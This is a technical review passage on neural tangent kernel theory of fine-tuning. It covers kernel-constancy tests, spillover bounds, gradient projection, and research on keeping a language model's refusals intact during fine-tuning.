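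Without feature learning, pretraining leaves the dot products between hidden states as they were at random initialisation, so a new output layer trained on those states gains nothing from it. Yang and Hu prove that, in the NTK limit, pretraining also gives no benefit when fine-tuning updates the whole network. They also tested word embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen". Embeddings trained in the NTK limit scored 0 per cent, while those from an infinitely wide network with feature learning scored 43 and 56 per cent when trained on two different corpora.

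A constant kernel also restricts which functions a network can learn from a given amount of data. The review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a result for a common class of kernels with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With about d^1.5 examples (roughly 32,000 for d = 1,000), kernel regression can learn only the linear part of the target function. Feature learning can do better if it changes the kernel to suit the target. For example, in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks were trained to judge whether two symbols are the same. Those that learned features reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols after training on enough symbols, whereas lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed far more data.

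For a language model, the constant-kernel theory fails if training substantially changes the dot products between final hidden states, because the logit kernel includes the term h(x′)·h(x). Small movements are compatible with the theory. If training moves both hidden states by 5 per cent of their lengths, their dot product changes by at most about 10 per cent of the product of those lengths. A 5 per cent shift in a hidden state along a refusal direction could still change whether the model refuses prompts near the threshold.

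The NTK results also assume random initial weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model whose Jacobians reflect the features it has learned. The linearised model can therefore use those features and predict sizeable changes in hidden states through J(x′)Δθ, even though the infinite-width theory predicts almost none. No theorem about random weights guarantees that a pretrained model's Jacobians stay constant during fine-tuning, so researchers have to test this on real models.

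## How well the tangent kernel describes real fine-tuning

Researchers test the constant-kernel description of fine-tuning in three ways. They compare the empirical tangent kernel before and after training, check whether the linearised model reproduces the trained model's outputs, and use the starting kernel to solve a task or choose training examples. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so success at any one of them does not prove that fine-tuning is lazy.

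### Three tests that can disagree

The model f(x) = w²x has a single weight and the tangent kernel 4w²x′x, so if training moves w from 1 to 2, every entry of the kernel grows fourfold. Researchers often compare two kernels by treating each as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine between them. Here the cosine is exactly 1, but the linearised model predicts that the output rises by 2x when it actually rises by 3x. The starting kernel still ranks training examples by influence in the right order, because all its entries grew by the same factor.

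The linearised model can also predict the outputs exactly even though the kernel changes. Let f(x) = bax with a = 1 and b = 0, a scalar version of LoRA. One gradient step on x = 1, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1, raises b to 1 and leaves a unchanged. The linearised model matches the updated model for every x, but the kernel, (a² + b²)x′x, has doubled. To first order, the same error on a new example would now move the outputs twice as far as the starting kernel predicts.

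A kernel that stays constant during fine-tuning can still be a poor guide to which data will help, because an update that strongly changes the model's output on another input may push that output towards a wrong answer.

The linearisation test has two versions. In the plug-in version, researchers take the weight change Δθ from a finished run and check whether J(x′)Δθ, computed with the starting Jacobian, matches the actual change on x′. In the retraining version, they train the linearised model separately and compare its final outputs with those of the real model. For f(x) = w²x the plug-in version fails, as above, but training the linearised model would move w to 2.5 and match the real output exactly. The plug-in version is relevant to explaining spillover after a run, and the retraining version to predicting it beforehand.

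### Image classifiers trained from scratch

The older evidence comes from networks with random starting weights. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two kernels. The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs, then at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed fixed.

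They also linearised the network partway through normal training and trained the linearised model from there. When they linearised after three or four epochs, the best test error was at most a third of what it was when they linearised at the random starting weights. When they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, the model roughly matched a network trained normally for all 200. Very small learning rates did not close the gap seen with early linearisation, so large steps were not its only cause.

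This gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to be more linear than training from scratch, since a pretrained model is long past the early phase of training. But the analogy is loose, because the linearised networks kept training on the same images, whereas fine-tuning usually involves new data and often a new task.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish computer-generated pictures of dogs and horses, and compared it with its empirical kernel at the starting weights and with its infinite-width kernel. With n examples, the error fell roughly as n to the power −0.307 for the network, −0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and −0.185 for the empirical kernel. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times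 as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical kernel. When the network was made 16 times wider, its exponent was −0.279, so its error still fell considerably faster than either kernel's.

The change in the kernel accounts for this advantage. When Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel from a trained network and fitted it to the same images, it was about as accurate as the network. The kernel kept improving as the network saw more images, up to about a million. They also disputed the idea of a fast phase followed by a slow one, because the kernel's test error fell at a steady rate on logarithmic axes from about half an epoch onwards. They consider this compatible with the earlier measurements, which used linear axes. On either reading, a kernel that is nearly constant over a short run may not be over a long one.

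### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues applied all three tests to RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters that fills in blanks in text. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label, and repeated the experiment on five random samples of the data.

The thresholds for passing these tests were generous. Regression with the starting kernel had to reach 90 per cent of fine-tuning's performance, and the linearised model, in the plug-in version, had to achieve half of fine-tuning's improvement. To count as constant, a kernel had to have an average relative change per entry below 2.0. An entry that keeps its size but flips its sign has a relative change of 2.0, so a kernel could pass even if almost every entry changed sign. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation and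 urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

Kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those also passed the other two tests. The table shows four tasks with 64 examples per label. Fine-tuning used Adam, which the last two columns approximate with a kernel built from the signs of the gradients.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Linearised model | Fine-tuned model | Kernel regression | Average relative change in kernel entries |
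|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 0.34 |
| CR (sentiment) | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 0.36 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 0.59 |
| SNLI (same question) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 0.62 |

The sentiment tasks look lazy by every measure. On MNLI and SNLI, the kernel easily passed the constancy test, but the linearised model captured only 35 and 26 per cent of the improvement. With 16 examples per label, the linearised model scored 43.6 on MNLI, worse than the model before fine-tuning. On AG News, which sorts news by topic, kernel regression did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but the linearised model did not reproduce the Adam runs. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large for lazy training, even though a smaller one could have solved the task.

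Kernel regression came much closer to fine-tuning when the task was written as a prompt. With a prompt, the model reads a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the logits for "great" and "terrible" serve as its outputs. Without one, fine-tuning uses a new classifier on top of the model. On SST-2 with 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3 with the prompt, against 89.0 for fine-tuning with SGD. Without the prompt, kernel regression scored 62.3 and fine-tuning scored 79.7.

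Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a pretrained model comes ever closer to solving the prompted task as its width grows, without any fine-tuning, then fine-tuning becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit. The reason is the one behind Chizat and colleagues' measure κ: outputs that start close to their targets have little distance to cover. The evidence for the theorem's assumption is thin. Between RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large, the average initial error fell on four of nine tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. (The larger model is also deeper, so this is not a clean test of width.)

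The paper attributes most of the failures to bad prompts. For TREC, which asks what type of answer a question needs, the prompt was just a blank and a colon, and with 64 examples per label the kernel scored 77.8 against 93.2 for SGD. For MNLI and SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences often made ungrammatical text. A separate experiment on sentiment supports this explanation. Removing the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt and keeping the blank lowered the kernel's score from 88.3 to 78.3, while fine-tuning still reached 88.1. So with a bad prompt, the starting kernel can do poorly on a task that the model learns well through fine-tuning.

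Fine-tuning with only the signs of the gradients worked about as well as Adam, which supports treating Adam's early updates as sign updates. But the asymmetric kernel that follows from this rule scored only 21.0 on TREC with 64 examples per label. A symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients scored 82.0, although it doesn't correspond to the actual update. Malladi and colleagues think the asymmetric kernel may have scored poorly because fitting it requires a non-standard method.

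The effect of more data varied by task. With SGD, as the number of examples per label rose from 16 to 64 to 512, the kernel's shortfall grew from 6 to 8 to 11 points on MNLI but shrank from 24 to 15 to 9 points on TREC.

### Computing the kernel of a larger model

RoBERTa's classification tasks need only a few outputs, which keeps the kernel small. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logit kernel for a single pair of positions has ten billion entries. The usual exact method avoids storing the Jacobians as well:

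K(x′, x)g = J(x′)(J(x)ᵀg)

A backward pass gives J(x)ᵀg, a direction u in weight space. Forward-mode differentiation then gives the Jacobian-vector product J(x′)u, the rate at which each output on x′ changes as the weights move along u. Setting g to select each output in turn produces the kernel column by column. The method is exact, but the number of passes grows with the number of outputs and pairs of inputs. Malladi and colleagues used it for the ordinary kernel. It does not work for the symmetric sign kernel, which needs the sign of each entry in both gradients, and computing that kernel took much more memory and time.

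The plug-in linearisation test takes far less compute because it needs one forward-mode pass per input, with u set to the weight change from the finished run.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, take a shortcut for models with eight billion parameters. They add up all the outputs for each input, compute one gradient of the sum, and take the dot product of two such gradients. This gives the sum of every entry of K(x′, x), whereas they want the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries only. The two can be very different. For

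K(x′, x) = [2, −2; −2, 2]

the trace is 4 and the sum of all entries is 0. If the two outputs are logits, a cross-entropy push of (−0.5, 0.5) still becomes (−2, 2), so the shortcut gives a score of zero to a pair of inputs that interact strongly. Logits are an awkward case in general: the entries of a cross-entropy gradient add up to zero, so training never pushes on the sum that the shortcut differentiates.

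Wang and colleagues defend the shortcut by reporting that gradients of different outputs had cosines below 0.02 on 100 examples from a legal task. Whether that is small enough depends on the cosines' signs. With 100,000 outputs and gradients of equal length, the kernel of an input with itself has 100,000 diagonal terms and about ten billion off-diagonal terms. If every cosine were +0.02, the off-diagonal terms would add up to 2,000 times the diagonal sum. With random signs, they would nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 3 per cent. Multiplying each output by a random sign before adding, using the same signs for both inputs, and averaging over several draws would estimate the trace without this bias.

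They save more work by using only the gradients of the LoRA parameters, which make up about 0.5 per cent of the total for Llama-3-8B. This gives the right kernel for a LoRA run but omits most of the interaction under full fine-tuning. Finally, they multiply each gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s to reduce it to p numbers. After rescaling, the dot product of two reduced gradients typically differs from the true one by about 1/√p times the product of the original gradients' norms. With p = 10,000, the typical error in the cosine is about 0.01. That hardly matters for two similar prompts whose gradients have a cosine of 0.8, but it is as large as the value being estimated for two unlike prompts with a cosine of 0.01.

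### Kernel direction and data selection under LoRA

Wang and colleagues tracked the kernel while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial text. The kernel was "not strictly constant", but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99.

If the cosine were exactly 1, only the kernel's size could change, and that would have the same effect as changing the learning rate. The run would follow the path set by the starting kernel at a different speed. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for cosines of at least 1 − ε, with an extra term that is at most

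√(2ε)/(1 − ε)

times the size of the starting kernel and of the output gradient. At a cosine of 0.99, this comes to 14 per cent. A cosine that sounds almost perfect therefore still allows a sizeable departure from the constant-kernel path, and the bound does not say which inputs it affects.

They then used the starting kernel to choose data. Given 1,000 examples from a specialist domain, such as medicine or law, their method searches a general collection of 1.8 million examples for 9,000 more. It keeps candidates whose hidden states resemble those of the domain examples, then ranks them by their average kernel value with the domain set. Training on the combined data improved average scores by 8.7 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from training on the domain examples alone.

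Those differences overstate the kernel's contribution, since the larger gains also reflect ten times as much data and the first filter. Even randomly chosen general data beat domain-only training. In a fairer comparison, the kernel method also beat other ways of picking the same number of examples, including LESS, an earlier selection method. So the ranking does seem useful, but it doesn't test the linearised model. The score doesn't use the correct answers or the model's errors, and it is higher for examples with large gradients. A method like this can work even when the linear approximation predicts the model's final outputs badly.

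### Keeping the weights close to where they started

If fine-tuning isn't lazy by itself, a penalty can make it lazier. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights. They apply the penalty only when it won't work against the fall in training loss. For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised models. But the bound keeps growing with training time, so it is of little use for long runs.

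Their experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, cross-entropy and AdamW. On SST-2, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Output gap to the linearised model | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 0.52 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

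Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger regularisation brings the two models closer. This holds when the penalty is large, and λ = 10 barely reduces accuracy. But λ = 2 cut the movement of the weights by 83 per cent while the output gap rose slightly. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the gap also shrank unevenly, and λ = 50 lowered accuracy by five points. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor proxy for linearity, which depends on how much the model curves in the direction they move.

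The same study used the starting kernel to predict how hard a task would be. On 32 training examples, it computed the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. With one choice of trainable weights, the condition numbers for IMDb, Yelp, SST-2 and CoLA were 10, 39, 451 and 2,320, and accuracy fell in the same order, from 89.5 to 73.3 per cent, though this is only four tasks. Within IMDb, however, the condition number ranged from 10 to 5,899 across different choices of trainable weights, while accuracy stayed between 89.5 and 89.6 per cent.

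### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, ran the plug-in test on published models with up to eight billion parameters. They were studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. For each model, they computed the KL divergence between its token probabilities and those of its linearised version. The divergence ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and was 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. At 17.9, the linearised model gives the fine-tuned model's own tokens probabilities that are typically tens of millions of times too low, so it is useless as a description of that model.

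The closest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, with divergences of 0.042 after reinforcement learning and 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Even these two differ in their data and in how long and hard their developers trained them, so the gap need not come from the algorithm. The results table also doesn't show how far each model had moved from its base. If reinforcement learning changed the output probabilities by a divergence of only 0.05, a linearisation error of 0.04 would mean a poor approximation. The pass mark of Malladi and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the share of the improvement that the linearised model captures.

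In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared kernels directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and measured the relative change in each entry of the MLP layers' kernel, computed on 256 examples. The changes clustered near zero after reinforcement learning but were much larger and more spread out after supervised fine-tuning. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that training a model on its own answers disturbs its older abilities less.

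Fine-tuning also became less lazy as it went on. When Nguyen and colleagues kept training on hard mathematics problems, from 512 up to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down and the model gradually forgot how to solve easier problems.

The large kernel changes under supervised fine-tuning don't necessarily contradict the cosines above 0.99 that Wang and colleagues found, also under supervised training. The runs differ in model, task and length, and one used LoRA. Even on the same run, one measure could also show a large change and the other a small one.

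### Small entries and harmful prompts

Suppose a model has one output, the margin by which it prefers refusing to answering, and consider its kernel on two harmless prompts and one harmful prompt, in that order:

Before: [10, 8, 0.5; 8, 10, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5, 10]

After: [10, 8, −0.5; 8, 10, −0.5; −0.5, −0.5, 10]

All the kernel entries between harmless and harmful prompts have changed sign. A step that lowers the margin on a harmless prompt used to lower it slightly on a harmful prompt, and now raises it. The cosine between the two kernels is still 0.995, because the large entries dominate it. The average relative change is 0.89, so this kernel would also pass the constancy test of Malladi and colleagues.

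A high whole-kernel cosine can therefore hide the changes that matter for spillover, especially when all the prompts come from one task, since a shared format tends to add a large common part to every entry. Entry-by-entry measures don't overlook small entries, but an entry close to zero can show an enormous relative change that has no practical effect. On TREC with SGD and 64 examples per label, the average relative change was 9.6, with a standard deviation of 13.4 across the five samples. A better check would compute the cosine and the change in size for the block of entries that links the two groups of prompts, with a projection large enough to keep its error below those entries.

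None of the tests above used pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. They used images, classification tasks, specialist domains and mathematics. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes closest, but the kernel norm it tracked would not change in the example above.

Hidden states have had even less attention. Nguyen and colleagues compared them before and after training, and found much smaller changes after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They subtracted the average hidden state, then measured how far the main directions of variation had rotated and how much the variation along them had changed. Both measures would be zero if fine-tuning only shifted every hidden state by the same amount along the refusal direction. The size of the change in hidden states also isn't evidence of whether their Jacobians stayed constant.

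The missing test is the plug-in test run on harmful prompts and applied to hidden states instead of outputs. It would take little compute for a model whose weights are public. Comparing the predicted and real changes along the refusal direction would show whether the first-order formula still holds at the end of a run on the prompts that matter for safety.

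## When fitting a few examples must change outputs elsewhere

A model with billions of weights can fit ten examples in many ways, some of which would barely change its other outputs, but gradient descent isn't designed to find those. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that when training is close to lazy, meaning that the Jacobians stay nearly constant, the solution gradient descent finds must in some cases change outputs on other inputs by at least a certain amount.

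### Spillover and tangent-space overlap

The theorem involves a small training set and a separate distribution of evaluation inputs, such as harmful prompts that a developer wants the model to go on refusing. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on the evaluation inputs. With J(x′) as the Jacobian of the output, a small weight change Δθ gives

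Spillover ≈ ½ Δθᵀ M Δθ, where M = E[J(x′)ᵀJ(x′)]

and E is the average over evaluation inputs. M has one row and one column for each parameter. For a vector v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared change in output per unit of movement along v.

Each gradient step moves the weights along a combination of the rows of the training examples' Jacobians. These combinations form the fine-tuning tangent space, and the total weight change Δθ stays in this space as long as the Jacobians stay constant. The tangent-space overlap γ measures how much outputs on the evaluation inputs change along the direction in this space that affects them least. Its square, γ², is the minimum of vᵀMv over unit vectors v in the space. If γ is above zero, gradient descent cannot move the weights without changing outputs on the evaluation inputs.

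With one training example and one output, the tangent space has a single direction, and the definition reduces to

γ² = E[K(x′, x)²] / K(x, x)

where K is the empirical tangent kernel. Because the formula squares the kernel entries, positive and negative ones do not cancel.

### The linear case

For f(x) = θ·x, the Jacobian with respect to θ at each input is the input itself. Let r be the vector of errors on the training examples and J_S the matrix that stacks their Jacobians.

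1. Fitting the examples requires J_SΔθ = −r. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value, σ_max, so Δθ must have length at least ‖r‖/σ_max.
2. Gradient descent keeps Δθ in the tangent space, so ΔθᵀMΔθ is at least γ²‖Δθ‖².
3. Combining the two gives a spillover of at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ_max)².

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0) and the model's output on it is 1 below the target. Gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0). If the evaluation inputs have mean zero and covariance diag(4, 1), then M = diag(4, 1), γ² = 4 and the spillover is ½ × 4 = 2, exactly the lower bound. If their covariance is instead diag(0, 5), the spillover is zero, because their first coordinate is always zero and only the first weight changed. The average squared distance from the training input is 6 in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

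### What the nonlinear proof adds

A network's Jacobians change during training, so the weights can move out of the initial tangent space, and J(x′)Δθ no longer gives the exact change in output. Awasthi and colleagues show that neither error can cancel the main effect if the required edit is small.

Awasthi and colleagues start from a standard result on lazy training, in which the training errors shrink geometrically and the weights move no farther than a constant times σ_max‖r‖/σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of J_S. Theorists normally use this upper limit to show that training converges. Awasthi and colleagues add a lower limit, ‖r‖/(2σ_max), because the weights have to move to fit the examples. The part of the movement outside the initial tangent space is of order ‖r‖², because it comes from errors multiplied by changes in the Jacobians. The error of the linear approximation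 is also of order ‖r‖². Halving the edit therefore halves the main change in output but quarters both of these second-order terms. For a small enough edit, the spillover is at least a constant times (γ‖r‖/σ_max)².

The theorem requires smooth Jacobians and linearly independent Jacobian rows for the training examples, but not infinite width. The largest edit it covers is proportional to γ, so it applies only to very small edits when the overlap is weak. Its constants are unspecified, so we cannot use it to calculate a figure for a particular network.

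Nor does a guaranteed spillover have to be large. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs with covariances Σ₁ (training) and Σ₂ (evaluation), Awasthi and colleagues obtain a lower bound proportional to

‖r‖² · tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / tr(Σ₁)²

If both covariances are the identity divided by the dimension d, the ratio of traces is 1/d. In 10,000 dimensions, ten training examples with errors of 1 each then guarantee a spillover on the order of 0.001. Spillover can be substantial only if the two sets of inputs vary mainly along the same directions.

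### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested a linear model and a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They trained the models on 5,000 inputs from two populations, A and B, then shifted the targets of a few inputs from A and fine-tuned on those. They measured how far the outputs moved on 1,000 new inputs from B and averaged the results over 40 random trials.

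In the first set of experiments, each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples and no shared directions, the mean squared change on B was 0.0026 for the linear model and 0.0062 for the attention model. With all six shared, it was 0.1555 and 0.1493. The tangent-space overlap computed before fine-tuning rose along with the change on B. Fine-tuning used Adam, so the pattern extends beyond the plain gradient descent that the theorem covers. But when all six directions are shared, A and B are the same population, so the largest changes show the model applying its new targets to unseen inputs from the population it was trained on.

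The second set gave both populations the same mean but made B more spread out. Spillover grew as B's inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning examples, which contradicts the idea that fine-tuning mostly affects nearby inputs. Much of this growth may be due to B's inputs being larger. In a linear model, a fixed weight change moves the output in proportion to the input's length, so quadrupling B's variance also quadruples the squared change in output.

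Finally, the researchers penalised distance from the starting weights. In the attention model with 100 fine-tuning examples, the weights moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. The linear example suggests why. A penalty of ½‖Δθ‖² would halve the weight change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). With covariance diag(4, 1), spillover falls from 2 to 0.5, but the model makes only half the intended edit, so spillover divided by the squared edit is still 2. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly reports that many stabilising methods mainly changed how fast a run moved along a shared curve of task loss against broader performance, without changing the curve.

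### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes squared loss, but language models train on cross-entropy. It also becomes weaker as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least effective direction in the tangent space, and each new example can add a direction with less effect. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with errors of 1 and 0, and the evaluation inputs have covariance diag(4, 0). The second direction has no effect on the evaluation inputs, so γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The actual spillover is still 2, so a low γ is not evidence that a dataset is safe to train on.

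Spillover is also squared, so it does not show whether a model refuses more or less. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap could explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a language model's behaviour broadly. They did not test any language models, though, and they say that confirming the explanation needs a more detailed study.

### Keeping updates orthogonal to other Jacobians

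The theorem assumes that the weights stay close to the fine-tuning tangent space. A training method that deliberately leaves it can avoid some of the spillover. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) do this for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. After each task, their method stores the gradients of the network's outputs on some of that task's examples. During the next task, it removes from every loss gradient g the components along the stored directions:

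g̃ = g − Σ_i (g·v_i / v_i·v_i) v_i

The vectors v_i are mutually orthogonal and span the same space as the stored gradients. A step along −g̃ leaves the stored outputs unchanged to first order. A small enough step also reduces the loss on the new task, unless g lies in the span of the stored gradients, in which case g̃ is zero and the network cannot learn.

In the linear model, let the training input be (1, 0), with the output again 1 below its target, and let the protected input be (0.6, 0.8). The loss gradient is (−1, 0). Removing its component along the protected input leaves (−0.64, 0.48), so a step with the same learning rate raises the training output only 64 per cent as much. To fit the example exactly, the weights have to change by (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The output on the protected input then stays the same, but the weight change is 25 per cent larger.

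Projection lowers the output on (0, 1) by 0.75, whereas ordinary gradient descent would have left it unchanged. Averaged over evaluation inputs with covariance diag(4, 1), projection increases spillover from 2 to 2.28. It protects the inputs whose Jacobians the developer stored, and others with similar Jacobians, but it may increase the change on the rest.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each using handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After training on all five in sequence, a small network was 60.6 per cent accurate on the first task with ordinary gradient descent and 79.5 per cent with projection. A competing method that stored old examples reached 85.5 per cent, and training on all the tasks together reached 93.2 per cent.

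They stored 200 gradients per task, each for only the correct label's logit. For a language model with seven billion parameters, 200 gradients would take up 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per number. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the past gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

The stored gradients also go out of date as the weights change, because they were computed at the end of the old task. Farajtabar and colleagues found that the method worked less well with large learning rates, which would be expected if the Jacobians had changed. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method is robust to forgetting when the tangent kernel stays constant, and identifies changes in the kernel as an important practical limit.

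### The overlap between two tasks

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, calculate how much projection has to remove. They also assume a constant kernel. Let V_old and V_new be matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases for the spaces spanned by the two tasks' Jacobians. The overlap matrix is

O = V_oldᵀ V_new

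and its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces, called principal angles. If θ₁ is the smallest of these angles and σ_old the largest singular value of the old task's stacked Jacobian, training on the new task changes the old outputs by a total squared amount of at most

σ_old² · cos²θ₁ · ‖Δθ‖²

In the linear example, the old task is the input (0.6, 0.8) and the new one is (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6, and the bound of 0.36 is exact because ordinary gradient descent moves the old output by 0.6, and 0.6² = 0.36.

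This upper bound uses the pair of directions that align best, whereas the lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues uses the training direction with the least effect. The two bounds can coincide when there is one training example, but they may be far apart when there are many, and the actual change then depends on which directions the training errors push along. Doan and colleagues also propose storing the principal components of the old gradients, instead of gradients from arbitrary examples, to cover the most important directions with a fixed amount of memory.

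Doan and colleagues also analyze methods that project against the gradient of the old task's loss instead of the gradient of the model's outputs. The loss gradient is close to zero for examples the model already handles well. They call this counter-intuitive, since those are the examples one would most want to protect. A prompt that the model reliably refuses is one such example.

### Gradient projection as a safety defence

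*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to fine-tuning services, where a customer's data may contain harmful examples. At every step, it computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a safety loss on a small set of harmful prompts. If the dot product of the two is negative, the customer's update would increase the safety loss, so the method removes the customer gradient's component along the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update.

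Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on movie-review sentiment with 5 to 25 per cent harmful examples mixed in. On average, it gave unsafe replies to 49.4 per cent of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 11.7 per cent with the best competing defence and 4.0 per cent with SafeGrad. SafeGrad lowered accuracy on the sentiment task by 0.6 points.

When a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, mixing 100 safety examples into the 1,000 training examples left 32.7 per cent of replies unsafe, compared with 11.7 per cent for a version of SafeGrad with the same kind of safety loss. These results don't isolate the effect of projection, because SafeGrad also gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, and the simple mixture does not.

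The standard version uses a different safety loss, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. Before the first step, the model being fine-tuned is still identical to the original, so the gradient of this loss is zero. The method therefore cannot remove anything until the outputs on harmful prompts have begun to change.

Harmless training data may not produce the gradient conflict that SafeGrad is designed to remove. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the fine-tuning and safety gradients on purely harmless data, and −0.16 on purely harmful data. To first order, training on the harmless data therefore barely changed the safety loss on average, and slightly lowered it. SafeGrad would rarely remove anything from such updates, even though harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

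### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation: an update can begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and curve towards them later. They measure safety as the average log-probability of a set of ideal replies, such as refusals to harmful requests, and call a fall in it a loss of safety. For a small weight change,

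Safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ over safety prompts x and the model's replies y. It is the matrix M from the spillover formula with extra weights that account for the softmax, so this safety loss is spillover measured by KL divergence.

The directions with the largest eigenvalues of F form a sensitive subspace, where small movements do the most damage. If this subspace had 1,000 dimensions in a model with seven billion parameters, a random weight change would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length there. Springer and colleagues argue that real updates are not random, and set out three conditions under which safety declines:

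1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for almost all of F, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace at the start.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg does have a substantial component there, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

The third condition matters because the gradient changes as the weights move. With very small steps, training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the weights move with velocity −g. The gradient then changes at the rate −Hg, which gives the weights an acceleration of Hg:

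θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The second condition implies that the first term has little effect on safety. The second term moves the weights into the sensitive subspace by a distance proportional to t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to t⁴.

Take two weights that start at zero, with g = (1, 0) and H = [0, c; c, 0]. Let the safety loss be ½λθ₂², so that only the second weight matters for safety. At first only θ₁ moves. But Hg = (0, c), so θ₂ reaches ct²/2, and the leading term of the safety loss is

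½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

For λ = 100 and c = 0.5, this is 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The exact solution of the equations of motion is 0.0805 at t = 0.4. Springer and colleagues offer this growth as an explanation for safety failures that look sudden but follow a smooth curve.

If the gradient has a small component in the sensitive subspace, the loss initially grows with t² instead of t⁴. With g = (1, 0.01), the first-order movement of θ₂ is larger than the curvature term until t = 0.04. The fourth-power law therefore holds only after the curvature term exceeds the first-order movement and before higher-order terms matter.

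### Can projection stop the drift?

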